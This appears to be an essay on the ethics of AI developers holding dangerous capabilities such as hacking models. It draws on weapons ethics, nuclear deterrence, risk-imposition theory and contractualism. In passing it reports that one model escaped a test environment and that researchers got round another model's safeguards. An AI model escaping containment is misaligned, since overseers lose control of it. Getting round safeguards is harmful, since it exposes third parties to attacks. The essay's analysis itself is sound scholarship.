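Galliott and Forge disagree more deeply about the duty to prevent harm. Galliott thinks that people with more power and resources have a stronger obligation to act when problems arise. If responsible manufacturers withdraw, less reputable ones may take up the work, whereas a careful designer could build a weapon that recognises a Red Cross symbol and calls off the strike. Anthropic uses the same reasoning when it bets on keeping safety-minded developers at the frontier. Forge replies that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy, so a designer cannot be blamed for declining the work.

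Forge takes this view from the moral philosopher Bernard Gert, who treated not harming as a rule and preventing harm as an ideal. The reason is that a person can avoid harming anyone, but she has limited help to give and must favour some people over others. This shows that nobody owes help to everyone, but not that a passer-by may leave the child in Singer's pond to drown. Most people think he must help, so they have to reject this part of Forge's theory. They can still accept the ban on weapons research, because a person can owe someone help without having the right to give it by dangerous means.

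Galliott adds that a ban on autonomous weapons would deprive people of a countermeasure against other autonomous weapons. Forge answers that if everyone agreed to the ban, there would be no such weapons. This doesn't help a country whose enemy has broken the agreement, which is the situation that defenders of holding dangerous capabilities say they are in.

### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the longest-running case of a capability that governments say they keep to protect people. In his *Foreword* (2021) to the journal issue that carried the debate between Galliott and Forge, Leveringhaus calls the academic discussion of nuclear weapons the most developed on any weapons technology. A state that relies on nuclear deterrence protects its own civilians by threatening to destroy an attacker's cities, which endangers the civilians who live there.

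Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) contains the best-known reluctant defence of nuclear deterrence. Walzer thought that a community may override the ordinary limits on war in a "supreme emergency", when it faces an imminent and horrifying danger. His example was Britain early in the Second World War, when bombing German cities seemed the only way to hold off a Nazi victory. Once that danger receded, the bombing was no longer excusable. Walzer argued that nuclear weapons had made the emergency permanent. He thought that destroying a city would be monstrous, but that threatening to do it might be the only way to prevent such an attack. He accepted the threat on the understanding that states would look for another way to keep the peace.

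People tolerate emergency powers largely because emergencies end, so an appeal to emergency is weak when the emergency is permanent. An AI developer that justifies each new model by the threat from the next one has this problem. It seems fair to hold the developer to Walzer's condition that it should be working towards a time when it no longer needs the exception.

Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) considers a case in which only a sincere threat of retaliation will prevent a devastating attack, and the threat will very probably work. If it failed, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and achieve nothing. It seems right to form the intention to retaliate in this case, though it would be wrong to carry it out. Yet most people believe that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka added that a rational and good leader couldn't form the intention,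 because she would know that she would have no reason to act on it, so she would have to make herself a worse person before she could protect her people.

Jeff McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985), doubted that the intention behind deterrence could matter so much morally. If wrongful intentions are forbidden at any cost, a state must give up its deterrent even when doing so makes nuclear war more likely. If the prohibition isn't absolute, the state has to compare the dangers of keeping the weapons with those of giving them up. A president who has secretly resolved never to fire has no wrongful intention, but the crews in the silos don't know he is bluffing, and a false alarm could still kill as many people.

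Anthropic and OpenAI have not threatened to retaliate against anyone's civilians, so Kavka's paradox doesn't arise for them. But merely possessing a dangerous capability creates a risk, because an AI model, like a missile, can do harm its owner never intended.

### Deterrence between AI projects

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) apply deterrence to the AI race. They defend a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks had proposed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. A state would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if it feared the rival was about to gain overwhelming power from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks. The clearest trigger would be a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help.

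Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas this scheme relies on disabling the project before it is finished. The saboteur needn't be identifiable, because the prospect of losing the project is supposed to deter by itself. Kavka's paradox also loses most of its force, since a state can wreck a computer system without killing anyone. It would regain that force if the sabotage were a missile strike on a staffed data centre.

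Iskander Rehman and colleagues object that such threats are coercive, and that a state with poor intelligence might strike too early. They also doubt that the threat would deter, since a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race creates these risks anyway and that inspections, clear warnings and graduated responses would reduce them. This reply depends on the inspections working, because two states that can't see each other's progress could make the same mistakes under the scheme as without it.

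If the scheme is sound, it may justify a state in keeping tools for sabotage, which could include models that can hack. It gives a private company no reason of its own to hold such a model. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's hope that the United States and its allies will keep a decisive lead, because under the scheme a lead that looked decisive enough would prompt a rival to attack.

### Is a general-purpose model a means to harm?

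Claude Mythos Preview is more like the truck than the rifle by Forge's test of primary purpose, because its hacking skill came with a general skill at coding. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, calls such an item dual use if there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, although its makers had another purpose. His complete ban applies to weapons research, so it doesn't cover a general model.

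GPT-5.6-Cyber comes closer to being a means of mass harm, because OpenAI trained it to build chains of exploits. But an exploit is more like a lock pick than a bullet, since whether it does harm depends on whose system it is used on and whether the owner agreed. A security team can run one against its own server without injuring anyone.

An innocent purpose doesn't free a developer of responsibility. In his chapter for Rappert and Selgelid, Forge argues that scientists are responsible for what they foresee as well as what they intend. His example is a researcher who reprocesses spent nuclear fuel for power stations and knows that the same process yields material for bombs. She is responsible for any bombs made this way, even if she meant only to help generate electricity. Anthropic is in the same position because it warned of the dangers itself. Forge's flat prohibition doesn't apply to it,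 but it must still justify the risk.

Forge's case is stronger for AI in one respect, because the claim that nothing is inherently defensive fits a hacking model better than it fits some military equipment. A person can own a bulletproof vest without owning a gun, but a developer can't keep a model's skill at repairing code and delete its skill at attacking it, because both consist of seeing how code can go wrong. Safeguards make the model refuse some requests but don't remove the skill.

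In another respect, AI weakens the case. A rifle designed in 1946 is still deadly because people are just as vulnerable to bullets now. But each software patch that users install reduces the harm that the capability can do later, even in a thief's hands. This effect is incomplete because programmers keep introducing new flaws.

For software, the effect of patching probably matters more than the impossibility of keeping only the defensive skill, but it offers no reassurance about biology. A working recipe for a pathogen would stay dangerous for as long as people could catch the disease, and Forge observes that once people know how to make a weapon, they always will. His case is therefore strong against a model that could help design a pathogen and much weaker against one that finds flaws in code. The case against a model trained specifically to write exploits is somewhere in between.

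### The doctrine of double effect

Philosophers have an old method for judging acts that do both good and harm. The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who believed that a private person must never intend to kill. He nevertheless allowed a man to fend off an attacker, because the man could intend only to save his own life while foreseeing that the attacker would die. Suzanne Uniacke, in another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, lists the four conditions on which the doctrine permits someone to cause a harm that it would be wrong to intend:

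1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person does not intend the harm.
3. The good result does not come about by means of the harm.
4. The good result is important enough to compensate for the harm.

Uniacke imagines a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. She swerves to avoid children on a crossing, although she may hit a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. The children would be just as safe if she missed him, which would not be true if she had used him as a human shield.

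A developer that keeps a model to repair software resembles this driver. The repairs would work just as well if nobody ever stole or misused the model. Nuclear deterrence is different because it works by endangering foreign civilians. A sincere threat to destroy a city includes a conditional intention to kill the people in it, so it fails the second condition. A company that kept a hacking model to threaten another country's hospitals would fail it for the same reason.

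Uniacke warns that dual-use research differs from a typical case of double effect, such as that of a driver who can see the pedestrian. A researcher often can't tell how likely misuse is, because it depends on what somebody else decides to do. Her closer comparison is a bartender who takes care over whom he serves but knows that some customer will eventually drive home drunk. The bartender still has a part in the customer's choice because he supplied the drink. Under the doctrine, he remains responsible for the harm he foresaw, in the sense that he must take it seriously when deciding what to do.

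He must also avoid the harm if he can get the good result without it. The driver should at least sound her horn. A developer should use safeguards, and should choose a less dangerous tool if one would do the job. Whether a less dangerous option would do is also the central issue in the dispute over making viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Meeting all four conditions makes an act permissible but doesn't make it obligatory, and the conditions don't settle whether the people at risk have a right to refuse.

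The fourth condition raises Forge's doubt again, because someone has to compare the good with a harm that nobody can predict well. A rifle's designer makes that comparison once, for every use that anyone will ever find for it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can repeat the comparison every few months and delete the model if the answer changes, although if the model had been stolen, the developer could delete only its own copy.

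## The case that holding must be justified to everyone it endangers

Under the doctrine of double effect, whether a risky act is permissible depends mainly on the aims and care of the person who does it. Some philosophers start instead from the person who bears the risk. They think anyone who endangers others owes each of them a justification, and that a large benefit to somebody else may not provide one.

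Imagine a patient in a hospital outside the United States. The hospital runs old, unpatched software and has no access to the restricted model that an American developer keeps for defence. The patient has never heard of the developer. If the model leaked, criminals could use it to shut down the hospital's computers, and she could be badly hurt.

To compare the accounts, suppose the model has a 1% chance of leaking, and a leak would seriously injure one in ten thousand patients in her position. Her own risk is then one in a million. If ten million people are in that position, the expected number of injuries is ten. But the injuries would all come from a single leak, so there is a 99% chance that nobody is hurt and a 1% chance that about a thousand people are.

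### Why a risk needs justifying when no harm follows

A case in Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) suggests that a developer can wrong the patient even if the model never leaks. A man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone who is asleep and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never finds out. Most people would still say that the man violated the sleeper's rights and that a bystander would have been justified in using force to stop him.

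Philosophers disagree about what the sleeper can complain about. As Steigleder explains in *Risk and Rights* (2012), Claire Finkelstein counts a risk as a harm in itself, even if no injury follows. Stephen Perry thinks a risk only reflects what people don't know. If a toxin makes a quarter of the workers in a factory ill, each worker either has the traits that make him vulnerable or doesn't, and the 25% risk is not a further harm to him. Perry still believes that imposing a risk can infringe a person's rights, because people also have an interest in the security of their basic interests.

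In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek argues that risks reduce people's autonomy. Someone who sets a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps in it. Kenneth Simons, who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2018, doubts that the loss of autonomy is the main complaint. He imagines a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside someone, where it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever that person does. Our hospital patient may be in a similar position. If she is on a ventilator, she has few options that a leak could take away, yet her complaint seems at least as strong as that of someone who could go to another hospital.

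### The problem of paralysis

If people had a right against every risk, nobody would be allowed to drive, because brakes sometimes fail, or to use a toaster, because it can start a fire that kills a neighbour. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

Asking for permission doesn't solve the problem. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out that requiring actual consent would give every member of society a veto over actions that expose them to risk. Our patient could then forbid the developer to keep its model, but she could also forbid a software maker to publish a patch, because the patch would show attackers how to get into hospitals that hadn't installed it.

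### A right against risk, with exceptions

The simplest exception is for small risks. If people have a right only against risks above one in 500,000, the developer does not infringe the patient's right, because her risk is half that.

Smith gives two reasons to reject such a threshold. Suppose the man with the revolver first picks it at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which is loaded. The risk to the sleeper is now below the threshold, but the man still may not pull the trigger for fun. The second reason, which Smith takes from David McCarthy, is that a threshold can favour spreading a risk over many people even when this makes it more likely that someone is harmed. A landowner can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. The threshold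 could favour the river, where the chance that he harms somebody is nearly two in three. Likewise, a developer whose model endangers ten million patients shouldn't be treated more leniently because the risk to each of them is small.

Robert Nozick suggested in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that roulette differs from driving or mining because it has no value for society and is not a normal or important part of people's lives. This distinction would favour a developer that repairs software. But Smith replies that making toast would be no worse if few people owned toasters, and that a murderous custom would be no better if it were popular.

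Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it offers another solution. Someone who will die without a drug may take it from a stranger's supply if there is no time to ask. He infringes the stranger's property right but doesn't violate it, because he has a good enough reason. McCarthy applies this distinction to risk. He thinks that imposing a risk always infringes a right, but that strong reasons can make it permissible. On this view, the developer may hold its model if the protection it provides outweighs the patient's burden. The developer still seems to owe her something, just as the man who took the drug ought to replace it.

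The objection is that this makes rights too easy to override. If making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, wanting breakfast is enough to override them. Steigleder avoids this by building the exception into the right itself, so that people have a right not to face risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons, though someone still has to decide which reasons are sufficient. He also recognises a right, within limits, to act in ways that endanger others.

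Oberdiek adds a useful rule for describing a risk. Someone who endangers coal miners should consider the risk to miners, not the lower average risk to everybody who lives in coal country. Similarly, a developer has to consider the risk to people in hospitals with unpatched software, and can't reassure our patient with the average risk to computer users. Simons asks how far the group should be narrowed, since inattentive miners face an even higher risk than miners in general.

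### What would normally happen

Smith proposes judging some risks by what would normally happen, and not only by probability. An outcome is normal in his sense if it needs no special explanation. If the revolver kills the sleeper, the death is normal because the bullet had to be somewhere, however many revolvers the man chose from. If a neighbour dies because someone made toast, the death would need a special explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith proposes that people have a right against risks of harm that would be a normal, or nearly normal, result of an action.

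By this test, the developer may hold a well-guarded model. A theft would need an explanation, such as a bribed employee or a faulty lock, so our patient's injury would not be a normal result of keeping the model. A theft from a poorly protected server would need much less explanation. The test applies similarly to models that act on their own. After Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a test environment, a second escape from the same kind of environment would have needed little explanation.

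Smith's account also works for the river case. If it is normal for an action to harm someone in a group, it must also be normal for the action to harm some particular member. If all the members are in the same position, each of them has the complaint. So a developer can't weaken the patient's claim by adding more patients to the group.

Smith acknowledges that the account depends heavily on how one describes the action. A leak may be an abnormal result of "keeping a guarded model" but a fairly normal result of "giving hundreds of thousands of people access to a model that criminals want". A high probability of harm should also matter, even if every accident has a special explanation. Smith notes that people could have rights against both kinds of risk. A developer would then have to show that a leak was improbable as well as abnormal.

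### A fair exchange of risks

Drivers endanger their neighbours and accept danger from their neighbours' driving in return. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson 2003) develops this fair exchange into a general answer to paralysis. *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp 2015) discusses a later version with two conditions. The risk must be part of a social practice that persistently seeks justice, works to the advantage of the person exposed and provides benefits that she uses. She must also have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in her position could have without losing those benefits.

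Our patient gets nothing from the restricted programme and has no influence over it, so by these conditions the developer may not expose her to the risk. The developer could reply that the relevant practice is computer security as a whole, which protects her bank and her telephone. Hansson does favour judging whole sectors, such as transport or healthcare, because industry would halt if each chemical had to benefit everyone it endangered, and no regulator could evaluate all of society's risks together.

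Morgan-Knapp objects that some people lose overall even when the benefits and risks of a whole sector are counted together. For example, the Amish, a Christian community that avoids much modern technology, face danger from cars they don't want to use. Even if the patient gains from computer security overall, her case doesn't meet Hansson's second condition, because she has no influence over the developer's decisions. The developer would have to give people like her some influence, for example by letting foreign health authorities take part in its reviews.

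### Whether she could reasonably reject it

According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so the small complaints of many people don't add up to a large one. She can't reasonably reject a principle because it burdens her if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

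*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) illustrates this with Bob, whose death would spare ten million people a slight discomfort. Bob can reject a principle that allows killing him, because none of the ten million has a complaint anywhere near as serious as his.

Unlike Bob, who knows he will die, our patient doesn't know whether the model will hurt her. Contractualists disagree about the point in time from which she should object. Ex ante contractualists judge a principle by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Ex post contractualists judge it by what people can be expected to suffer in the end, even if nobody can say in advance who will suffer it.

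Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case about a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with one paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Frick favours the second vaccine, although about a thousand children would die, because it gives every child better prospects. He points out that if only one child were at risk, she could sensibly accept the same gamble.

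But all of Frick's children stand to gain from the vaccine, while our patient gains nothing from the model. Ex ante contractualists can still allow the holding by comparing her complaint with other people's. Suppose the model reduces the risk to a patient in a partner hospital by five in a million. He would lose more from a ban than she loses from the holding, so she can't reasonably reject the holding.

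Morgan-Knapp also judges by prospects but reaches a stricter conclusion. He thinks a person can reject a risky activity if she expects to lose by it and nobody has done anything to make up for that. On his view, the developer may go ahead only if it first makes her safer or gives her a benefit that outweighs the risk. This seems closer to the idea that attracts people to contractualism, that nobody should have to lose simply because others gain more.

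Sophia Reibetanz gave an example against the ex ante view. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains one unexploded mine. You could remove it, but you would catch pneumonia. If you leave it, it will do one labourer ten times as much harm as the pneumonia would do you. Each labourer has a 1% chance of being the one injured, so each has an expected burden only a tenth as bad as yours, and the ex ante view lets you leave the mine in place. Yet you know that it will seriously injure someone. It seems wrong to discount that person's complaint merely because you don't know who it will be.

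The ex ante view also seems to allow a rule that picks a few people at random for dangerous medical experiments, since everyone might have better prospects under it. Frick replies that a policy must be justifiable to each person at every stage, and no one could justify the experiment to an unwilling subject just before it begins. So an AI developer needs a justification when it trains a model, and another when it discovers that someone has copied the model or when it is about to publish details of a flaw that it knows our patient's hospital can't fix.

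By this reasoning, however, the developer might be better off not knowing which hospitals are vulnerable, because known victims have stronger complaints than unknown ones. Korbinian Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), rejects Frick's argument for giving identified people this priority. Oberdiek's view that people have a duty to investigate before they act would prevent the developer from benefiting from deliberate ignorance.

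### Judging by what people finally suffer

Ex post contractualists give the injured labourer's complaint its full weight, but this could bring back paralysis. Endörfer uses a case from Rahul Kumar in which ten million people live under flight paths but never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of injury from falling aircraft parts. Someone will almost certainly be hurt. If that person's injury outweighs the inconvenience to any passenger who has to stay at home, nobody may fly. Aaron James, in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), describes a dilemma in which the ex post view makes the risks of most public policy hard to justify, while the ex ante view is hard to tell apart from adding up burdens and benefits.

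Our patient and the people under the flight paths each face a one-in-a-million risk of injury, and the two groups are the same size, so the expected number of injuries is ten in both cases. The probability of injury and the expected number of injuries are two of the technical meanings of "risk" that Hansson lists in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). But the aircraft will almost certainly injure someone, while the model probably won't injure anyone.

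This matters because Endörfer applies the strict ex post test only to foreseeable harm, meaning harm that is almost certain to have at least one victim. He adds that this is roughly the case when each of *n* people has a one-in-*n* risk. That rule of thumb doesn't work for a leak, which would harm all the victims together or none of them. The chance that anyone is hurt is only 1%, so an ex post contractualist could discount our patient's complaint after all. It would be strange if a developer could escape the strict test because its accident would hurt a thousand people at once.

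The answer, I think it fair for a contractualist to say, lies in the fact that Scanlon tests general principles and not single acts.

A principle that lets this developer hold its model also lets other developers hold theirs. If a hundred models each had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. Harm to somebody in the patient's position would then be close to foreseeable, even though each developer could truthfully say its own risk was small.

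Once the harm is foreseeable, whether holding the model is justified depends on what it protects. If it only saves banks money, a patient who may die has the stronger objection. If patients elsewhere would die without it, their objections to giving it up are as serious as hers. Some contractualists then decide by the number of people on each side, which is how Endörfer would justify letting ambulances speed if that saves more people than it kills.

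Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two views by judging from the ex post standpoint but letting people object both to what they suffered and to the risk they lived under. In Frick's case, a child with a paralysed leg can complain of the paralysis and of having been certain to suffer it, while a child who dies can complain of death and of having faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of it. If serious risks count heavily enough, the paralysed child has the stronger total complaint, and the second vaccine is the right choice after all.

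To assess holding, Suikkanen would compare an injured patient in our hospital with someone injured because the developer had no model to protect him. If their injuries are equally bad, the one who lived under the greater risk has the stronger objection. With the numbers above, that favours holding. But Suikkanen says that, by giving risk more or less weight, some version of his view can match whatever verdicts turn out to be plausible. This protects the view from counterexamples, but it gives a developer little guidance until someone sets the weight.

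Barbara Fried doubts that any version can succeed. She argues that nobody can manage risk without trading some people's interests against others', which contractualists refuse to do. Frick partly concedes the point. He imagines a mining company that can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on safety for a million others, saving 20,000 lives. He thinks the company owes the trapped miner a rescue but should still spend the money on safety, because what we owe to each person is only one part of morality. By the same reasoning, our patient could have a valid complaint against the holding even if it was right overall.

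### Contractualism in work on AI

Recent writers have applied contractualism to the choices AI systems make. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) defends it as a guide for aligning such systems with human values. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) recommends Scanlon's version for social robots and chatbots because it offers a structured way to compare the reasons of everyone a decision affects.

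Both proposals concern how a machine should treat people, not whether a developer may keep a dangerous one. Still, a company that trained its model to act only on principles nobody could reasonably reject would find it awkward to exempt its own conduct. The harder objection is that a chatbot usually deals with a few people and can ask about their interests, while holding a dangerous capability endangers millions of strangers. Contractualists disagree most about how to apply their theory when so many people are at risk.

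### What compensation would change

Endörfer's main argument concerns Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm to a falling aircraft part. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury, leaving him no worse off than if nobody had flown. An airline could promise that sum to anyone it injures. Or it could pay everyone under the flight path fifty cents in advance, which is $500,000 multiplied by a one-in-a-million chance of injury, and owe Jeb nothing more.

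Someone who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer one offer to the other, and would take a dollar in advance instead of either. So the ex ante view can't explain why Jeb should get more than a small sum. Endörfer finds this callous and thinks it counts in favour of the ex post view, which requires the airline to repair the injury itself.

Ex ante contractualists can answer that everyone has a duty to help an injured man, whatever he accepted beforehand. Endörfer replies that if this duty covers only a trip to the hospital, it still leaves Jeb far worse off than he needs to be. If it covers the full $500,000, the ex post view would also allow air travel, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage, that it forbids less.

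Using the same figures, our developer could pay ten million patients fifty cents each, at a total cost of $5 million. Endörfer would instead require it to compensate only the people injured by a leak. The expected cost is the same, but if the leak happened, the developer would need $500 million at once, and it could pay little of that if the leak also ruined the company.

To get round this problem, Morgan-Knapp suggests that regulators could hold companies strictly liable, so that victims needn't prove carelessness, and make them pay in advance into a fund large enough for the worst case. For AI, the fund would also have to pay victims without requiring them to prove which model the attackers used, since a patient in a hospital without working computers probably couldn't.

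Few mechanisms yet exist to make AI developers answer to the people they endanger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents mostly assigned primary responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies, but identified other groups as the most vulnerable. According to the paper, other dangerous industries bridge this gap with liability regimes and other mechanisms that are "nascent or absent" for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to define acceptable risk among its unsolved problems.

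Offering compensation also doesn't always justify endangering people. Money can't compensate the dead, and someone may not fire a revolver at a stranger's legs even if he is willing to pay the medical bills. Endörfer thinks the stranger can reject being shot at whatever the payment, as he can reject discrimination or threats to his autonomy. A developer that skipped cheap safeguards because it had good insurance would be open to a similar complaint.

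### What benefit and consent would change

The developer may find it easier to make our patient safer than to pay her. Her hospital's old software already exposes her to ordinary criminals. Suppose they impose a risk of ten in a million on her, and the developer pays for engineers who cut it by a fifth. That lowers her risk by two in a million, while the holding adds one, so the holding now improves her prospects. This meets Morgan-Knapp's condition and gives her the kind of benefit Hansson requires. A patient whom a leak later injures would still have an ex post complaint, so the developer would still need the fund.

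Consent would do most to justify holding on rights-based accounts, because people can waive a right. A hospital's managers could accept the risk in return for engineering help and early warnings, but that wouldn't mean the patients had agreed. A health ministry might have a better claim to speak for patients, if they could vote it out. For a patient with only one hospital within reach, the developer's repairs to the software would matter more than a request for her consent.

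## The case against leaving the decision to private developers

Compensation, repairs and consent might each resolve the hospital patient's complaint about the risk, but the developer would still decide whether to offer them. Some critics think a company shouldn't choose alone who gets protection from a danger that threatens everybody, even if it would choose well. Some of them want to put dangerous capabilities under public authority, so that someone accountable to the public makes the choice, while others want to spread the capabilities widely, so that nobody, including a government, has a monopoly on defence.

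### Power that outsiders cannot contest

Suppose one family owns the only working well in a village during a drought and shares the water generously. The neighbours have enough to drink, but they could do nothing if the family changed its mind. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people who depend on someone else's goodwill lack freedom even when nobody mistreats them. A slave with a kindly master is unfree, for example, because the master could interfere at any time without answering to anyone. On this view, the neighbours need some control over the well, such as a council that can overrule the family.

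When an AI company restricts access to a model, software maintainers depend on its decision about who can use it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, complained that Project Glasswing's first group left out many critical projects, including some that the internet is built on. Liverton Security reported the complaint and said that Anthropic did not respond to it publicly. Anthropic had invited open-source maintainers to apply through another of its programmes, so Stenberg may have been able to get access that way, but the company announced no way to appeal against a refusal.

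Anthropic could answer that it understands its own model better than anyone else. But David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) argues that knowing best doesn't by itself entitle anyone to be in charge. A doctor may know what her neighbour ought to eat and still have no right to control his meals. Expertise is a good reason to consult a developer, and perhaps to let it run the model under rules that someone else sets.

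Withholding a dangerous model differs in two ways from a business's ordinary choice of customers, which a company might also cite in its defence. A baker can turn down a wedding order without owing the whole town an explanation, but the couple can go to another baker. In April 2026, an organisation that Anthropic turned away had almost nowhere else to go. The couple also face no risk from the cakes the baker sells to other people, while an excluded hospital is exposed if the model leaks. As more companies offer such models, excluded organisations will have more alternatives, but competition won't reduce the risk from leaks and may increase it.

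The political scientist Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes how companies acquire this power without seeking it. Regulators increasingly ask who may use a model and for what, rather than whether it should exist. This requires someone to monitor users, judge their intentions and intervene when their behaviour looks suspicious, which only the provider can do. Companies therefore become "de facto gatekeepers" for strategically important technology. Reddie grants that they may have expertise that governments lack, but points out that their commercial incentives don't necessarily match the public's objectives.

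### Builder, tester and seller

Anthropic built Mythos Preview, ran the tests that showed it was dangerous, announced the danger and sold access to the model. Mint commented soon after the launch that such claims would normally be treated with scepticism, because Anthropic stood to benefit if people thought its model was far more brilliant than any before it. The company's annualised revenue had just reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Once their free credits ran out, partners would pay five times the price of Anthropic's earlier model, Opus, according to Mint.

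A high price may only reflect the cost of running a larger model, and Mint thought it might be worth paying. Still, a company that can charge five times as much for a restricted model has a reason to keep it restricted for longer than safety requires. It also has a reason to admit more paying partners than is safe. These incentives have opposite effects on access, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

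Mint still took the warning seriously, partly because the project's partners included Apple, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic's competitor Google. But Google is also an investor in Anthropic and offers Mythos Preview through its cloud service, so it stood to gain from the model's success. Software makers patched flaws the model had found, which is better evidence that the danger was real. The partners were also badly placed to judge whether Anthropic had chosen the right companies and organisations, since they were the ones chosen.

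In April, the company stood to gain if people believed that the model was dangerous. By June, it was selling a public version and had filed confidentially to sell shares, so it stood to gain if people believed that a way round the safeguards was minor. Both claims could well be true, but much of the evidence for each came from the company, whose income depended on people believing them.

Disclosing a conflict of interest helps customers, who can discount what the seller tells them, but it does little for the hospital patient, who isn't buying anything. Protecting her would require that whoever tests the model or decides who may use it earn nothing from the result.

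### Giving the capability to everyone

OpenAI, itself a gatekeeper, objected on practical and moral grounds to deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves" in its April 2026 post *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*. No company's staff can examine every clinic and volunteer programmer who needs help, so OpenAI wanted automated checks of identity and other signs of trust. The moral objection is that picking favourites among legitimate defenders would be arbitrary, so OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria". The trade publication TechInformed reported that the company's action plan, also from April, would extend access to federal, state and local governments and to smaller providers of critical infrastructure.

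Published criteria are better than an invitation list because applicants can see what they have to show and whether the company treated others the same way. But OpenAI writes the criteria, applies them and can change them. An identity check is also only a rough guide to what someone will do. OpenAI's argument is therefore a stronger objection to a short list of defenders than to letting a company decide who is on the list.

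Taken literally, the objection to central choice is an argument for releasing open-weight models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has defended something close to this in the Wall Street Journal, calling a balance of power the foundation of safety. On this view, if everyone has powerful AI, the law-abiding majority can use it to hold off the malicious minority. Supporters add that millions of users will find and fix a model's faults, as they have with open-source software for decades. They also warn that the alternative concentrates power in a central government and one or two companies.

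David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, criticises this position in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. Strategists spent careers working out how two nuclear powers could keep a stable peace, he writes, and nobody has shown that 8.3 billion people with powerful AI would reach one. Even if they did, there might be a period of carnage first. Users can repair accidental faults, but this doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Wroe also notes that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from his strategy, and asks why it should be trusted with computer attacks if it can't be trusted with the worst danger.

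That last argument is weaker than it looks, because someone could consistently favour open models for software and oppose them for biology, where defence is much harder. Wroe is more convincing when he denies that authoritarian control is the only alternative to open release, since elected governments can regulate access without monopolising it.

The most serious objection to open release is that nobody can undo it, even if criminals turn out to be using the model. A company that hosted the model could cut off their access. Reddie notes that US export rules have so far exempted open-weight models because nobody can practically contain a model's spread once its developer has published it. A developer that wrongly withholds a model delays defenders, but it can correct that mistake by publishing the model a month later.

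Some defenders, though, want a model because it is permanent. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer raises its prices or its government changes its policy. Users of Anthropic's newest models learned in June 2026 how much that could matter.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On Friday 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody.

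The government relied on a 2018 law on exports of emerging technology. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) doubted that the law allowed this use. Export rules cover things that cross a border, but Anthropic's models stay on servers and foreign users reach them remotely.

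One reason officials gave, in Lutnick's letter, was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The immediate trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet, which makes its report more credible. An unnamed official said the National Security Agency had reviewed the findings and seen enough evidence of a serious vulnerability, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*.

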